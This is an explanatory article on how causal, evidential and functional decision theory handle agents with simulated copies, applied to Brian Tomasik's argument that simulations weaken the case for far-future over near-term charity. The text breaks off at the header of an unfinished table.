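# Decision theory for agents whose choices are correlated with simulated copies of themselves

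## The choice between near-term and far-future help, and why simulated copies matter

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts whose results are uncertain. Its standard examples involve one agent making one choice. Some philosophers and writers on charity have asked what changes if the agent has exact copies, for instance in computer simulations, that all make the same choice. The answer matters most for whether a person who wants to do good should help beings who are alive now or try to influence the very distant future.

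Brian Tomasik illustrates the choice with two charities in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. The Humane Slaughter Association makes the killing of farm animals less painful, which should help millions of animals in the coming decades. Donating to it is a near-term intervention, an act valued for its effect on beings alive in that period. The Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik helped to create, studies how altruists could steer humanity's long-term course. Donating to it is a far-future intervention, valued for its effect on beings who may live thousands to billions of years from now. He fears that a surviving humanity would colonise space and multiply suffering, so he wants to fund work that would make the future more humane without changing the odds of human extinction.

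### The plain case for the far future

The usual way to make such a choice is to compare the expected values of the possible acts. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of sparing 1,000 animals has an expected value of 100 animals spared, so by this rule it is better than a grant certain to spare 50.

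The rule seems to heavily favor the far-future charity over the near-term one. Tomasik sketches the argument with a future that contains the equivalent of 10^38 humans for 10^10 years. He supposes that the far-future charity is only 1% better than its rival at pushing that future in a good direction, and he gives it no credit for near-term results. He credits the near-term charity with helping up to billions of animals. He scales both charities' far-future effects by a "small multiplier", which represents how little of that future anyone can expect to change. The 1% advantage is then worth 0.01 × 10^38 × 10^10, or 10^46, times the multiplier. Since the near-term charity helps roughly 10^9 animals, the far-future charity wins whenever the multiplier is larger than about 10^-37.

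There are good reasons to think the multiplier is small. The far future may never arrive, or may contain few minds. Random noise or evolutionary pressures may erase the effects of what we do now. Our descendants may prevent most of the preventable suffering without our help, and it is hard to know which changes would be improvements. Defenders of far-future priority reply that these reasons combined do not justify a multiplier anywhere near as small as 10^-37.

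Tomasik calls the resulting view "far-future fanaticism". It holds that near-term effects on welfare are negligible compared with far-future effects, except as a means to them. He believed something like it from about 2006 to 2013. Decision theorists use "fanaticism" more broadly. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the claim that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and likewise for bad outcomes. Russell finds two recent arguments for the claim unpersuasive. So one could resist the sketch by denying that expected value is the right guide when probabilities are this small. Tomasik thinks that if the sketch is wrong, its reliance on expected value here is the most likely error.

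He also points out that every charity has side effects on the long-run future, so the total effects of two charities probably do not differ even by a factor of thousands. The enormous ratios apply only to each charity's intended effects.

The argument from simulated copies still uses expected value, but with different inputs. It starts from another reason to think the multiplier is small, which is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were among the very few beings able to influence so many others. Most of the other reasons reduce the value of far-future work by a fixed factor. The reduction from this one may grow with the size of the future, and if it grows in proportion, a larger future does not strengthen the case for far-future work.

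### The simulation argument

The best-known reason to think that we may not occupy that position comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer running the right processes in enough detail would be conscious. He then estimates costs. Simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take about 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, so it could get through all of human history in one second with less than a millionth of its capacity. Bostrom concludes that at least one of the following is true:

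1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physical law permits.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations in significant numbers.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The number of simulated histories for every real one, R, is the product of three quantities: the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. The simulated share of people like us is then R/(R + 1). To use invented figures, if one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, then R is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people like us are simulated. Because each interested civilisation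 could run so many simulations, R is small only if one of the two fractions is extremely close to zero.

Bostrom adds a principle of indifference. If a person knows that some fraction of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and has no evidence about which group she belongs to, her confidence that she is simulated should equal that fraction. He suggests spreading belief roughly evenly over the three alternatives, and does not conclude that we live in a simulation.

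Only some simulations matter for the choice between the charities. Robin Hanson's *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, built so that one person from the future can attend. The simulation lasts one night and contains little beyond the people in the building, so it has no slaughterhouses and neither charity could do any good there. A full-Earth simulation is detailed enough to give experiences to most of the people and animals that seem to exist on Earth. Near-term help for animals does some good in such a simulation if it runs for at least a few decades. Far-future help does good only in simulations that run into the far future, and most full-Earth simulations probably don't.

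The main reason is that a long future full of advanced computers would take a great deal of computing power to simulate. Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that the same resources could run a great many short simulations instead. Emulating a planet-sized computer probably takes at least a planet-sized computer. Bostrom argued that if simulating even one posthuman civilisation takes too many resources, we should expect our simulators to end the simulation when we are about to become posthuman. Bostrom (2001) had already told Hanson on a mailing list that simulators would often do so.

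Tomasik gives further reasons in the version of the essay that the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts. Simulators might take a special interest in the period just before a civilisation colonises space, because so much depends on it. A simulation that starts from known conditions also drifts further from real history the longer it runs. And most things whose durations we can observe, such as computer processes and companies, are short-lived. These points involve guesswork about simulators' motives. The point about computing requirements is firmer, because it assumes only that computing power is limited.

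### Two opposed reactions

Hanson argued that the mere possibility of being simulated should change how people live, because they should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds they might be in. If few simulations run through all of human history, the world is more likely to end soon than it would otherwise be. So, other things equal, people should care less about their own future and humanity's, and live more for today.

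Bostrom disagreed. He told New Scientist (2002) that anyone who changed their life over the idea would be "a mad loony".

Hanson's advice is less helpful to altruists than it may look. He was writing about people with the ordinary mix of human desires, and he also advised caring less about distant strangers, since a simulation might leave them out. More importantly, his reasoning lowers the value of helping the far future without raising the value of helping in the near term.

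A 2013 discussion on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, exposed the limits of that approach. Stafforini (2013), in *The simulation argument and human extinction*, considered each of Bostrom's alternatives. If the first is true, we will go extinct soon anyway. If the third is true, the simulators will plausibly restart the simulation after we kill ourselves. Extinction is about as bad as classical utilitarians suppose only if the second is true, so anyone who thinks posthumans might run ancestor-simulations should worry about extinction less than before. Aron Vallinder replied in the same thread that the adjustment was too small to matter. With a credence of one third in each alternative, the expected value of preventing extinction falls to a third of what it was, which is still astronomical.

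Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, drew the opposite lesson from Hanson's. Tomasik quotes his comparison with a man who believes that he is Napoleon. Everyone else with that belief is in a mental institution, but the man should still act like Napoleon, because if he is right his actions matter a great deal. By analogy, a person who is probably simulated should act as though she lives in base reality, the world that is not itself a simulation. Suppose that there are 10^12 simulated Earths for every real one and that far-future work, done on the real Earth, achieves 10^30 times as much as near-term work. A chance of about one in 10^12 of being on the real Earth still leaves the far future ahead by a factor of about 10^18. (These figures are only an illustration.)

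This argument works as long as the odds of being on the real Earth stay fixed while the stakes rise, and they may not. A larger future has more computing power. If a constant share of it goes to full-Earth simulations, then doubling the size of the future roughly doubles the number of simulated Earths and halves the chance of being on the real one, so the expected value of far-future work stops growing. Vallinder could answer that his one-third credence in a world without ancestor-simulations does not shrink as the future grows, and that the Napoleon argument can rely on that world alone. But both he and Vassar assume that an astronomical prize is being compared with a near-term benefit of ordinary size, an assumption Tomasik later rejected.

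### Deciding for every copy at once

Suppose there are 1,000 full-Earth simulations and one real Earth, and a donor on each faces the same choice with the same thoughts. If these donors are copies of one another, they will all decide alike. Paying for humane slaughter would then reduce animal suffering on all 1,001 Earths, while far-future research could succeed only on the real one, because the simulations have no far future. On this view, the donor's choice should depend on how many of her copies are simulated, not on whether she is, which she may never learn.

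A copy here is a physical process that runs the same decision procedure as you on the same inputs, so it chooses what you choose. Parts of its environment can differ from yours, since Tomasik requires only that its current sensory inputs and behaviour match yours for some period, which may be short. Causal decision theorists disagree with evidential and functional decision theorists about whether you may take credit for what your copies do.

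The idea grew partly out of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and claims the power to save an unimaginable number of people. The stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile, however improbable the claim. Hanson proposed that the prior probability of being able to affect so many people should fall as their number rises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, connected this with simulations. He noted that if your present experience occurs in 10^20 ancestor-simulations for every time it occurs in base reality, this dilutes your probable influence on the future. Tomasik argued that if you are all of your copies, simulations instead increase your influence, and increase the influence of near-term acts the most.

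In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to two 2011 posts by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the LessWrong contributor steven0461 asked whether there is more value in controlling structures that probably exist many times over or in having a minute chance of controlling the entire universe. Tomasik later used this question as his epigraph. He credits Stafforini's forum post with starting his own thinking on the subject. In his June 2013 reply to that post, he wrote that his actions would matter far less in a smaller universe because he would have fewer copies to influence. He also noted that trying to make ancestor-simulations rarer by discouraging them would make sense to an evidential decision theorist but not to a causal one.

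Tomasik developed these ideas in 2013 and 2014, wrote the full essay in June 2016 and last updated it in March 2018. A short post announcing the essay linked its central argument to Stuart Armstrong's "anthropic decision theory", in which an agent decides on behalf of everyone whose situation she cannot tell apart from her own. Tomasik roughly calculated that far-future work was still more valuable than near-term work by several orders of magnitude, far less than the factor of 10^30 that a fanatic might claim. He was unsure enough of his inputs to leave the question open.

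His comparison depends on four quantities:

- N is the expected amount of experience in the far future, in units of the experience on Earth in the near term. An N of 10^30 means that the far future holds 10^30 times as much experience as Earth does over the next century or two.
- F is the share of far-future experience that consists of full-Earth simulations of the period we seem to live in. N times F is the number of simulated Earths per real one. Even a tiny share can produce many copies: if N is 10^30 and F is 10^-20, there are 10^10 simulated Earths for each real one.
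- T is the intensity weight, or how much more it matters to affect a unit of far-future experience than a unit of present experience. It could be well above 1 if future digital minds feel more intensely than we do, or if it is easier to control what they feel. If most simulations serve historical research, it is closer to 1.
- D is the far-future discount: how much less likely or less strongly an act has its intended effect in the far future than in the near term. It is well below 1, because we are less sure which acts will help and because later generations may undo them.

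## What causal, evidential and functional decision theory each count

Under causal, evidential and functional decision theory alike, people should maximise expected value. The theories differ in which probabilities go into the calculation, and in particular in whether an agent's beliefs about what her copies do should change with the act she is considering. A donor with 1,000 copies can therefore count all of their good deeds in favour of her choice only if the right theory allows it.

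### The formulas

In the formulas below, a is an act you could choose, x is everything you have observed, and V is the value of the outcome. E[V | condition] is the expected value of V under that condition, calculated using your degrees of belief as probabilities.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the a with the highest E[V | x, act = a].
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the a with the highest E[V | x, do(act = a)].
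- Functional decision theory (FDT): choose the a with the highest E[V | do(output on x = a)].

An evidential decision theorist evaluates an act a by conditioning on it. She supposes she has just learned that she chose a, and updates her other beliefs accordingly, including those about things she cannot affect. She considers the best act to be the one she would most like to learn she had chosen.

A causal decision theorist treats an act as an intervention, written do(act = a). The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate do(act = a), you set the act to a, recalculate the probabilities of everything downstream of it in the graph, and leave all other probabilities unchanged.

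Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference between conditioning and intervening with a population of smokers and non-smokers. Conditioning compares the people who smoke with those who do not, while intervening compares a world in which everyone smokes with one in which no one does. One could estimate the evidential quantity by watching similar people make the choice, and the causal one by running a randomised trial.

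*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out FDT, the newest of the three theories. A functional decision theorist intervenes on the output of her decision procedure, the function that turns her beliefs, goals and observations into a choice. She then recalculates everything that depends on that output, including the behaviour of any other system that runs the same procedure.

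Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and illustrate it with calculators. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If they are also the same colour, that is a coincidence, and a different colour in one would not have meant a different colour in the other. Evidential decision theorists count both correlations, causal decision theorists count neither, and functional decision theorists count only the matching answers.

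The theories agree whenever your act is correlated only with its own effects. Copies violate that condition because their choices match yours without being caused by yours.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Suppose that you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each of you can cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
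|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, copy gets $1,001,000 |
| You defect | You get $1,001,000, copy gets $0 | $1,000 each |

Each of you cares only about your own winnings, and you both know that you reason in the same way.

Under CDT, your choice does not cause your copy's choice, so you assign the same probability p to your copy cooperating whichever act you are considering. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so you defect. Your copy reasons the same way, and you each leave with $1,000.

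Under EDT, learning that you cooperated would make you certain that your copy did too, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. FDT gives the same values because you and your copy run the same procedure, so setting its output to "cooperate" sets it in both rooms. Under both theories, you cooperate, which is worth $999,000 more than defecting.

We can invent rules that extend the game to more copies. Each player can keep $1,000 or give it up, and each player who gives it up causes every other player to receive $1,000,000. With one copy, this is the original dilemma. With 1,000 copies, you receive $1,000,000,000 if everyone cooperates and still receive $1,000 if everyone defects.

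| Value to you of cooperating rather than defecting | 1 copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| EDT | +$999,000 | +$999,999,000 |
| FDT | +$999,000 | +$999,999,000 |

The CDT figure does not change because you still control only your own $1,000. You do better by keeping it, no matter how many of the others give up theirs.

Unlike altruistic donors, these players are selfish. A causal decision theorist who cared about everyone equally would cooperate in both games, because giving up $1,000 causes someone else to gain far more. So donors and their copies are not in a prisoner's dilemma. But evidential and functional decision theorists still multiply the benefit of a donation by the number of correlated donors. If each of 1,001 donors can spare 100 animals some pain, a causal decision theorist counts 100 animals when she evaluates her choice, while an evidential or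 functional one counts 100,100.

### Newcomb's problem, and a predictor who simulates you

The best-known dispute between the theories is over Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and you can take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. The problem doesn't mention copies, but the predictor may have made her prediction by simulating you.

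Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 either way. A functional decision theorist takes one, because she reasons that the predictor's model of her works like a twin, so its output changes with hers whenever she imagines choosing differently.

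The predictor does not have to be nearly this good. With these sums, EDT favours one box as soon as her accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Philosophers have never agreed on the answer. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer. Neal (2026) defends CDT in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, and thinks the debate has stalled because people rarely ask how the predictor could make her predictions.

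Neal argues that a merely good predictor could sort people into categories and use statistics about how each category chooses, but that an almost perfect one would have to simulate your thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was not you. So when you choose, you may be the simulation, in which case your choice determines what the predictor puts in the box.

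This changes what CDT recommends. Neal assumes that you have a one-half probability of being the simulation, and that the simulated person wants the real one to be rich. Taking one box costs you $1,000 if you are real, but gains the real person $1,000,000 if you are simulated. The expected causal effect is ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000, or $499,500 in favour of taking one box.

The corresponding EDT figure is $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, or about $999,000. This is almost exactly double the CDT figure of $499,500 because there are two of "you", and under CDT each counts only what its own choice causes. The two CDT figures add up to the whole benefit, but under EDT each of you already counts the whole benefit, so adding the two EDT figures would count it twice.

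Neal concludes that the appeal of taking one box against a near-perfect predictor is not evidence for EDT, because CDT also recommends one box in the only situation where such a predictor could exist. The argument depends on the simulated person caring about the real one. If you cared only about what happened to you, whether you were real or simulated, your choice as a simulation would make no difference to you, and CDT would again favour taking two boxes. Altruists already have this concern for others, so a causal decision theorist who may be simulated can give some weight to helping simulated beings.

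### The smoking lesion and the charge of managing the news

Critics of EDT usually object that it leads people to seek good news about things they cannot change, which the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news". In the standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

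If nearly all smokers have the lesion, learning that you smoked would be very bad news. EDT therefore seems to forbid smoking, even though abstaining wouldn't protect anyone. CDT recommends smoking because smoking doesn't cause the lesion. FDT also recommends it, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of your reasoning and its presence doesn't depend on what your decision procedure outputs.

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed an answer for evidentialists. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, and you can feel whether you want to. Once you have noticed this desire (the "tickle"), your act provides no further evidence about the lesion. Your probability of cancer is then the same whether or not you smoke, so EDT recommends smoking.

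Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this reply works here. They also argue, in EDT's defense, that if everyone in a population followed EDT and abstained, there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

Neal tries to repair the example by supposing that the lesion affects how people decide but not their desires, so that there is no tickle to notice. He argues that an evidential decision theorist would then pay a small sum to find out whether she had the lesion, and would smoke whatever the answer was. This looks like a waste of money. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, thinks the repaired example is impossible. He replies to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem that a person faces different problems before and after she gets the information, because her act stops being a symptom once she knows.

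Some versions of the tickle reply imply that knowing your own mind removes every correlation between your act and things outside your control. Under these versions, EDT also stops counting a donor's copies, and it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed's discussion of the prisoner's dilemma suggests that a player's decision remains evidence about the other player's when the two share a way of deliberating, and not just an inclination. Neither can learn how the deliberation will end by inspecting her desires at the start. She finds out only by deciding. This seems right for exact copies, since you can know everything about your own motives and still not know what your copy will do until you know what you will do.

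A harder case for EDT involves blackmail. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites. So EDT has her pay, however well she knows herself, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

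Evidentialists could respond by evaluating the policy of paying from the standpoint of someone who has not yet received a letter. Someone with that policy gets termites as often as anyone else and loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound, so the policy is bad news. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call the resulting view "updateless" EDT, because its followers ignore what they have observed when they rank policies. They think it could probably stand in for FDT in practice.

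### Can a correlation give you control?

The twin dilemma is a stronger objection to CDT if the twins are deterministic programs with the same code and inputs. Barring a malfunction, one cannot cooperate while the other defects, yet CDT compares the acts partly by the value of outcomes in which their choices differ.

Suppose that one twin begins 99% sure that the other will defect. Her causal expected value is $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. But she knows that she will receive $1,000,000 if she cooperates, so she should expect that amount from cooperating, not $10,000. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem sometimes complain that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, but she can't make that complaint because her case has no predictor.

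Ahmed makes a related objection using bets on the past, which need no twin. In a version with the sums above, the world is deterministic, and you win $1,000,000 if its state last Monday leads you to press the left button today. You get $1,000 for pressing the right button. You cannot affect last Monday's state, so under CDT you press the right button. You are then certain to get $1,000, and you could have worked this out in advance.

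Defenders of CDT reply that a correlation, however strong, does not give you control. On this view, the person who presses the right button makes the best choice available to her, since Monday's state had already cost her the million. Neal supports this reply by arguing that whenever your choice is correlated with someone else's and neither causes the other, some common cause explains the match. Whatever that cause is, you gain $1,000 by defecting, so defecting is better even if you don't know what the cause is.

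He illustrates this with pairs of embezzlers in a prisoner's dilemma. When the pairs are drawn at random from a single population, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors. Cooperators can do better overall only if there are several groups with different habits and each embezzler's partner comes from her own group. They are then richer because they tend to belong to cooperative groups, but cooperating does not change which group an embezzler belongs to.

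Neal also gives an example in which counting correlations leads to an odd result. A voter who supports the liberal candidate is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerant people tend to be liberal, but conscientious people tend to be conservative. Conscientious people decide whether to vote in a similar way, so her decision to vote would be evidence of high turnout among them, and most of them support the other side. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home, even if voting is almost no trouble for her.

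These examples are persuasive about people who merely resemble one another, but it is less clear that they apply to deterministic copies. An embezzler can defect while her partner cooperates, whatever group they come from, but deterministic twins must choose alike. Explaining the match by common causes does not make the mixed outcomes possible. Neal's other argument, that you may be the simulation, does not help either, because you gain $1,000 by defecting whichever twin you are. To keep CDT, one has to accept that a selfish agent can choose correctly while knowing that the other choice would have come with $1,000,000.

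Many critics would say that this settles the matter, because agents who follow CDT end up poorer. Sjölander objects that people in the debate often claim that one theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposes imagining that a theory is imposed on a whole population, for instance through education, and comparing the average results. This is more precise, but it may not persuade a causalist about twins. Imposing a theory on both twins changes both choices at once, and the dispute is over whether one twin can do that by choosing.

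CDT faces a different difficulty when your best act depends on what you expect to do. In an example that Levinstein and Soares adapt, Death has predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he is waiting in the city he predicted. You value your life at $1,000. If you are 90% sure that you will stay, the causal expected value of staying is $100 and that of fleeing is $899. But as you become confident that you will flee, staying looks better. Some causal decision theorists say you should deliberate until you are indifferent, which happens when you are 50.05% sure that you will stay. Levinstein and Soares point out that you die in either city, and that about half the time you have also paid for the trip.

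### What FDT needs that no one has supplied

Under FDT, you refuse to pay the blackmailer, as under CDT, and cooperate with your twin, as under EDT. But FDT gives an awkward verdict when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the larger box only if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 in the other box when you see the larger one full. You see the $1,000,000. Under CDT and EDT, you take both boxes, since you already know what they contain, whereas under FDT you leave the $1,000 behind.

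The reason is that the FDT formula does not update on x, which here is the sight of the full box. A functional decision theorist asks which output, for the case in which she sees a full box, has the best results overall. People who would leave the $1,000 can expect about $990,000 from the whole game, and people who would take it about $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the verdict on these grounds, and add that followers of CDT or EDT would bind themselves to take one box if they had the chance beforehand. A critic can grant this and still object that the person looking at the two full boxes is throwing away $1,000.

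You do not need to accept this verdict in order to count your copies. MacDermott and colleagues separate two features of FDT. One is updatelessness, the refusal to update on observations. The other is a notion of logical causation, on which a change in what your source code does is a change in every machine that runs it. They work out what follows when each feature appears with or without the other:

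| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Exact twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |

In their analysis, updatelessness produces the choice with transparent boxes, and logical causation produces cooperation with the twin. A person who finds the transparent-box choice unacceptable could adopt FDT with updating and still count her copies' actions as effects of her decision.

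Logical causation has problems that are harder to dismiss. If your procedure outputs "cooperate" on a given input, that output is logically necessary, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate defecting, a functional decision theorist has to ask what the world would be like if the procedure had output "defect" on that input, which is logically impossible. Philosophers have no accepted method for answering such questions.

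Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that its formula requires a graph of what depends on the decision procedure's output, and they don't know how to construct one from observation and experiment. For CDT, a randomised trial can show what depends on an act. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that no one can yet say, even in principle, how a functional decision theorist would find out what she needs to know.

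Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may turn out to be necessarily true. People also notice when others are predicting them and take it into account. A functional decision theorist only has to work out how particular things, such as a prediction of her choice, would differ if her procedure had a different output, so she does not need a general theory of impossible suppositions. These points make it plausible that people can use FDT in simple cases, but they do not supply a method for cases in which people's intuitions conflict.

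It is also unclear when two processes run the same procedure. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full statement of FDT requires an account of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work. A deterministic program and its duplicate obviously run the same procedure, but the answer is less clear for two human donors. Suppose both decide to pay for humane slaughter after the same calculation, but one was thinking about lunch halfway through. They run the same procedure if we describe it as "do the calculation and follow the result", but not if we describe it neuron by neuron. The broad description could give a donor many more copies than the narrow one, and FDT does not yet include a rule for choosing between the descriptions.

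An evidential decision theorist does not need such a rule. She only needs to estimate how likely each of the other donors is to make the same choice as she does, and that estimate can range from no correlation to certainty.

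## Calculating the value of each intervention with perfect copies

The comparison is simplest when the correlation is certain. Suppose every donor on the real Earth has an exact copy on each simulated Earth, and we know F, the share of far-future experience that consists of full-Earth simulations. CDT, EDT and FDT then rank the two interventions the same way, although they assign them very different values. If the future is large enough to contain many simulated Earths, the far-future intervention is better than the near-term one when T × D is greater than F, and worse when it is less.

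Tomasik derives this result in the essay hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk. His version also includes terms for alien civilisations and the human share of Earth's experience. Most of them cancel, and the result is easier to see without them.

### Units

Tomasik measures experience by its "sentience", which he defines as the morally relevant complexity of a mental life. His unit is a year in the life of a typical human. If a fly has a hundredth of a human's sentience, 100 flies living for a year add up to one unit. He keeps T separate from N because he treats the strength of a feeling as its own factor.

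He writes E for the total experience on Earth in the near term. Since N is already in units of E, we can set E to 1.

S is the value of the near-term intervention, and S = 1 stands for whatever small improvement a donation makes to one Earth. L, the value of the far-future intervention, is in the same units. No donor affects all of the experience on Earth, but this doesn't change the ratio of L to S. If a donation improves only a billionth of near-term experience, both values shrink by a factor of a billion. D accounts for any reason to expect a weaker influence on the far future than on the near term.

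### One real Earth and three simulated ones

Tomasik illustrates the calculation with a cartoon universe of four civilisations, one of which began on Earth. Together they have 26 squares of far-future computing, and each square holds as much experience as Earth does in the near term. N, the average number of squares per civilisation, is 6.5. Three of the squares contain full-Earth simulations.

The real Earth has 8 squares ahead of it in the picture, but Tomasik uses the average of 6.5, which includes civilisations that go extinct before they colonise space. People on Earth don't know whether humanity will be one of those, or how much computing power it will have if it survives.

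A causal decision theorist who could be on any of the four Earths has a one-in-four chance of being on the real one. Near-term help is worth 1 wherever she is. Far-future work is worth 6.5 × T × D if she is on the real Earth and nothing if she is in a simulation, so its expected value is 1.625 × T × D.

An evidential or functional decision theorist considers all four donors together. If all four choose near-term help, they improve four Earths, for a total value of 4. If all four choose far-future work, the real donor achieves 6.5 × T × D and the other three achieve nothing. The L/S ratio is 6.5 × T × D ÷ 4, which is again 1.625 × T × D.

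Suppose that T is 1 and D is one half. Without simulations, far-future work would be 3.25 times as valuable as near-term help. With three simulated Earths, it would be about 0.81 times as valuable, so near-term help would be better.

### The general formula

For each real Earth there are NF simulated ones, which makes NF + 1 Earths in total. Under CDT, the calculation has four steps:

1. The donor cannot tell which Earth she is on, so she gives each the same probability. Her chance of being in base reality is 1/(NF + 1).
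2. Near-term help works on all of these Earths, so S = 1.
3. On the real Earth, far-future work affects N units of experience. Each has weight T, and the work succeeds at strength D, so it is worth NTD. In a simulation it is worth nothing.
4. Multiplying NTD by the chance of being in base reality gives L = NTD/(NF + 1).

The equal probabilities come from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says you should reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers in the actual world. Tomasik's reference class is the humans who think they live on Earth before space colonisation. He had moved on from this style of reasoning by 2016, but he used it because scholars know it well. The same probability follows from Bostrom's simulation argument, with NF in place of Bostrom's ratio of simulated to real histories.

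Under EDT or FDT, all NF + 1 donors make the same choice:

1. If they choose near-term help, they improve every Earth, so S = NF + 1.
2. If they choose far-future work, only the real donor succeeds, so L = NTD.

In this version the donor does not multiply L by her chance of being in base reality. She may well be simulated, but the real donor makes the same choice, so if she funds far-future work, it still gets done on the real Earth. If she counted her copies in S and also multiplied L by 1/(NF + 1), she would count the simulations against the far future twice. In the cartoon universe, this mistake would make her ratio a quarter of the correct value.

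Both calculations give L/S = NTD/(NF + 1). Dividing the top and bottom by N turns this into:

**L/S = TD/(1/N + F)**

When NF is large, 1/N is tiny compared with F, and the ratio is close to TD/F.

Tomasik's own derivation counts copies of one person instead of copies of Earth. A full simulation of Earth in 2016 contains about seven billion humans, one of whom is you. He therefore assumes that your copies have a constant fraction of the human experience on real and simulated Earths. This fraction multiplies both L and S, so it cancels.

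Aliens might simulate Earth, and our descendants might simulate alien planets, so Tomasik's F covers simulations of every planet whose inhabitants are about to colonise space. He assumes that Earth's share of those simulations equals humanity's share of the real civilisations at that stage. This would be true if every civilisation simulated all the others in proportion to how common they are. It would also be true if only our descendants simulated us and spent a typical share of their computing on it.

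Under this assumption, each of the four home planets in the cartoon universe has three simulations. Twelve of the 26 squares contain a planet, so F is 12/26 and NF is 3, as it should be. If simulators found Earth ten times as interesting as the average planet, there would be ten times as many simulated Earths for each real one. With a large N, this would reduce L/S to about a tenth of what the formula gives.

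### A set of numbers for which the interventions tie

Tomasik had already published a simpler version of the calculation in a LessWrong comment on *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* (Sinick 2013). He links to the comment in his 2016 essay and suggests that readers may find it easier to follow. He probably wrote the comment in 2014, since its unit is the number of humans alive that year.

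The comment has different letters, and gives the L/S ratio as ie/f:

| Comment | Essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| i | T | i covers only how intensely future people feel, while T also covers how well we can control what they feel |
| e | D | None of substance (e stands for "entropy", and is unrelated to the essay's E) |
| f | F | f is a share of future people, while F is a share of future experience |

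The difference between f and F affects how one should estimate them. A full-Earth simulation contains animals as well as people, and near-term help may be aimed at the animals. Suppose, for illustration, that humans account for a tenth of the experience on Earth, and that the humans in full-Earth simulations account for 10^-5 of all far-future experience. F is then 10^-4, because it includes the animals in those simulations. Someone who left them out would underestimate the number of simulated Earths by a factor of ten. The comment's f also includes anyone who thinks she is on Earth around 2014, even if her simulation contains only one building.

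Tomasik's example in the comment has f = 10^-4, i = 10^2 and e = 10^-6. In the essay's notation, T × D is 10^2 × 10^-6, or 10^-4. Dividing by an F of 10^-4 gives a ratio of 1, so the two interventions are equally good. He offers these figures to show that focusing on the far future is not obviously better, and does not claim they are his best estimates. He says he tried several variations on the calculation and kept getting a result close to ie/f.

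### Why the size of the future drops out

The comment does not specify N. The next table keeps its other figures and tries futures of different sizes:

| N | Simulated Earths per real one | S under CDT | L under CDT | S under EDT or FDT | L under EDT or FDT | L/S |
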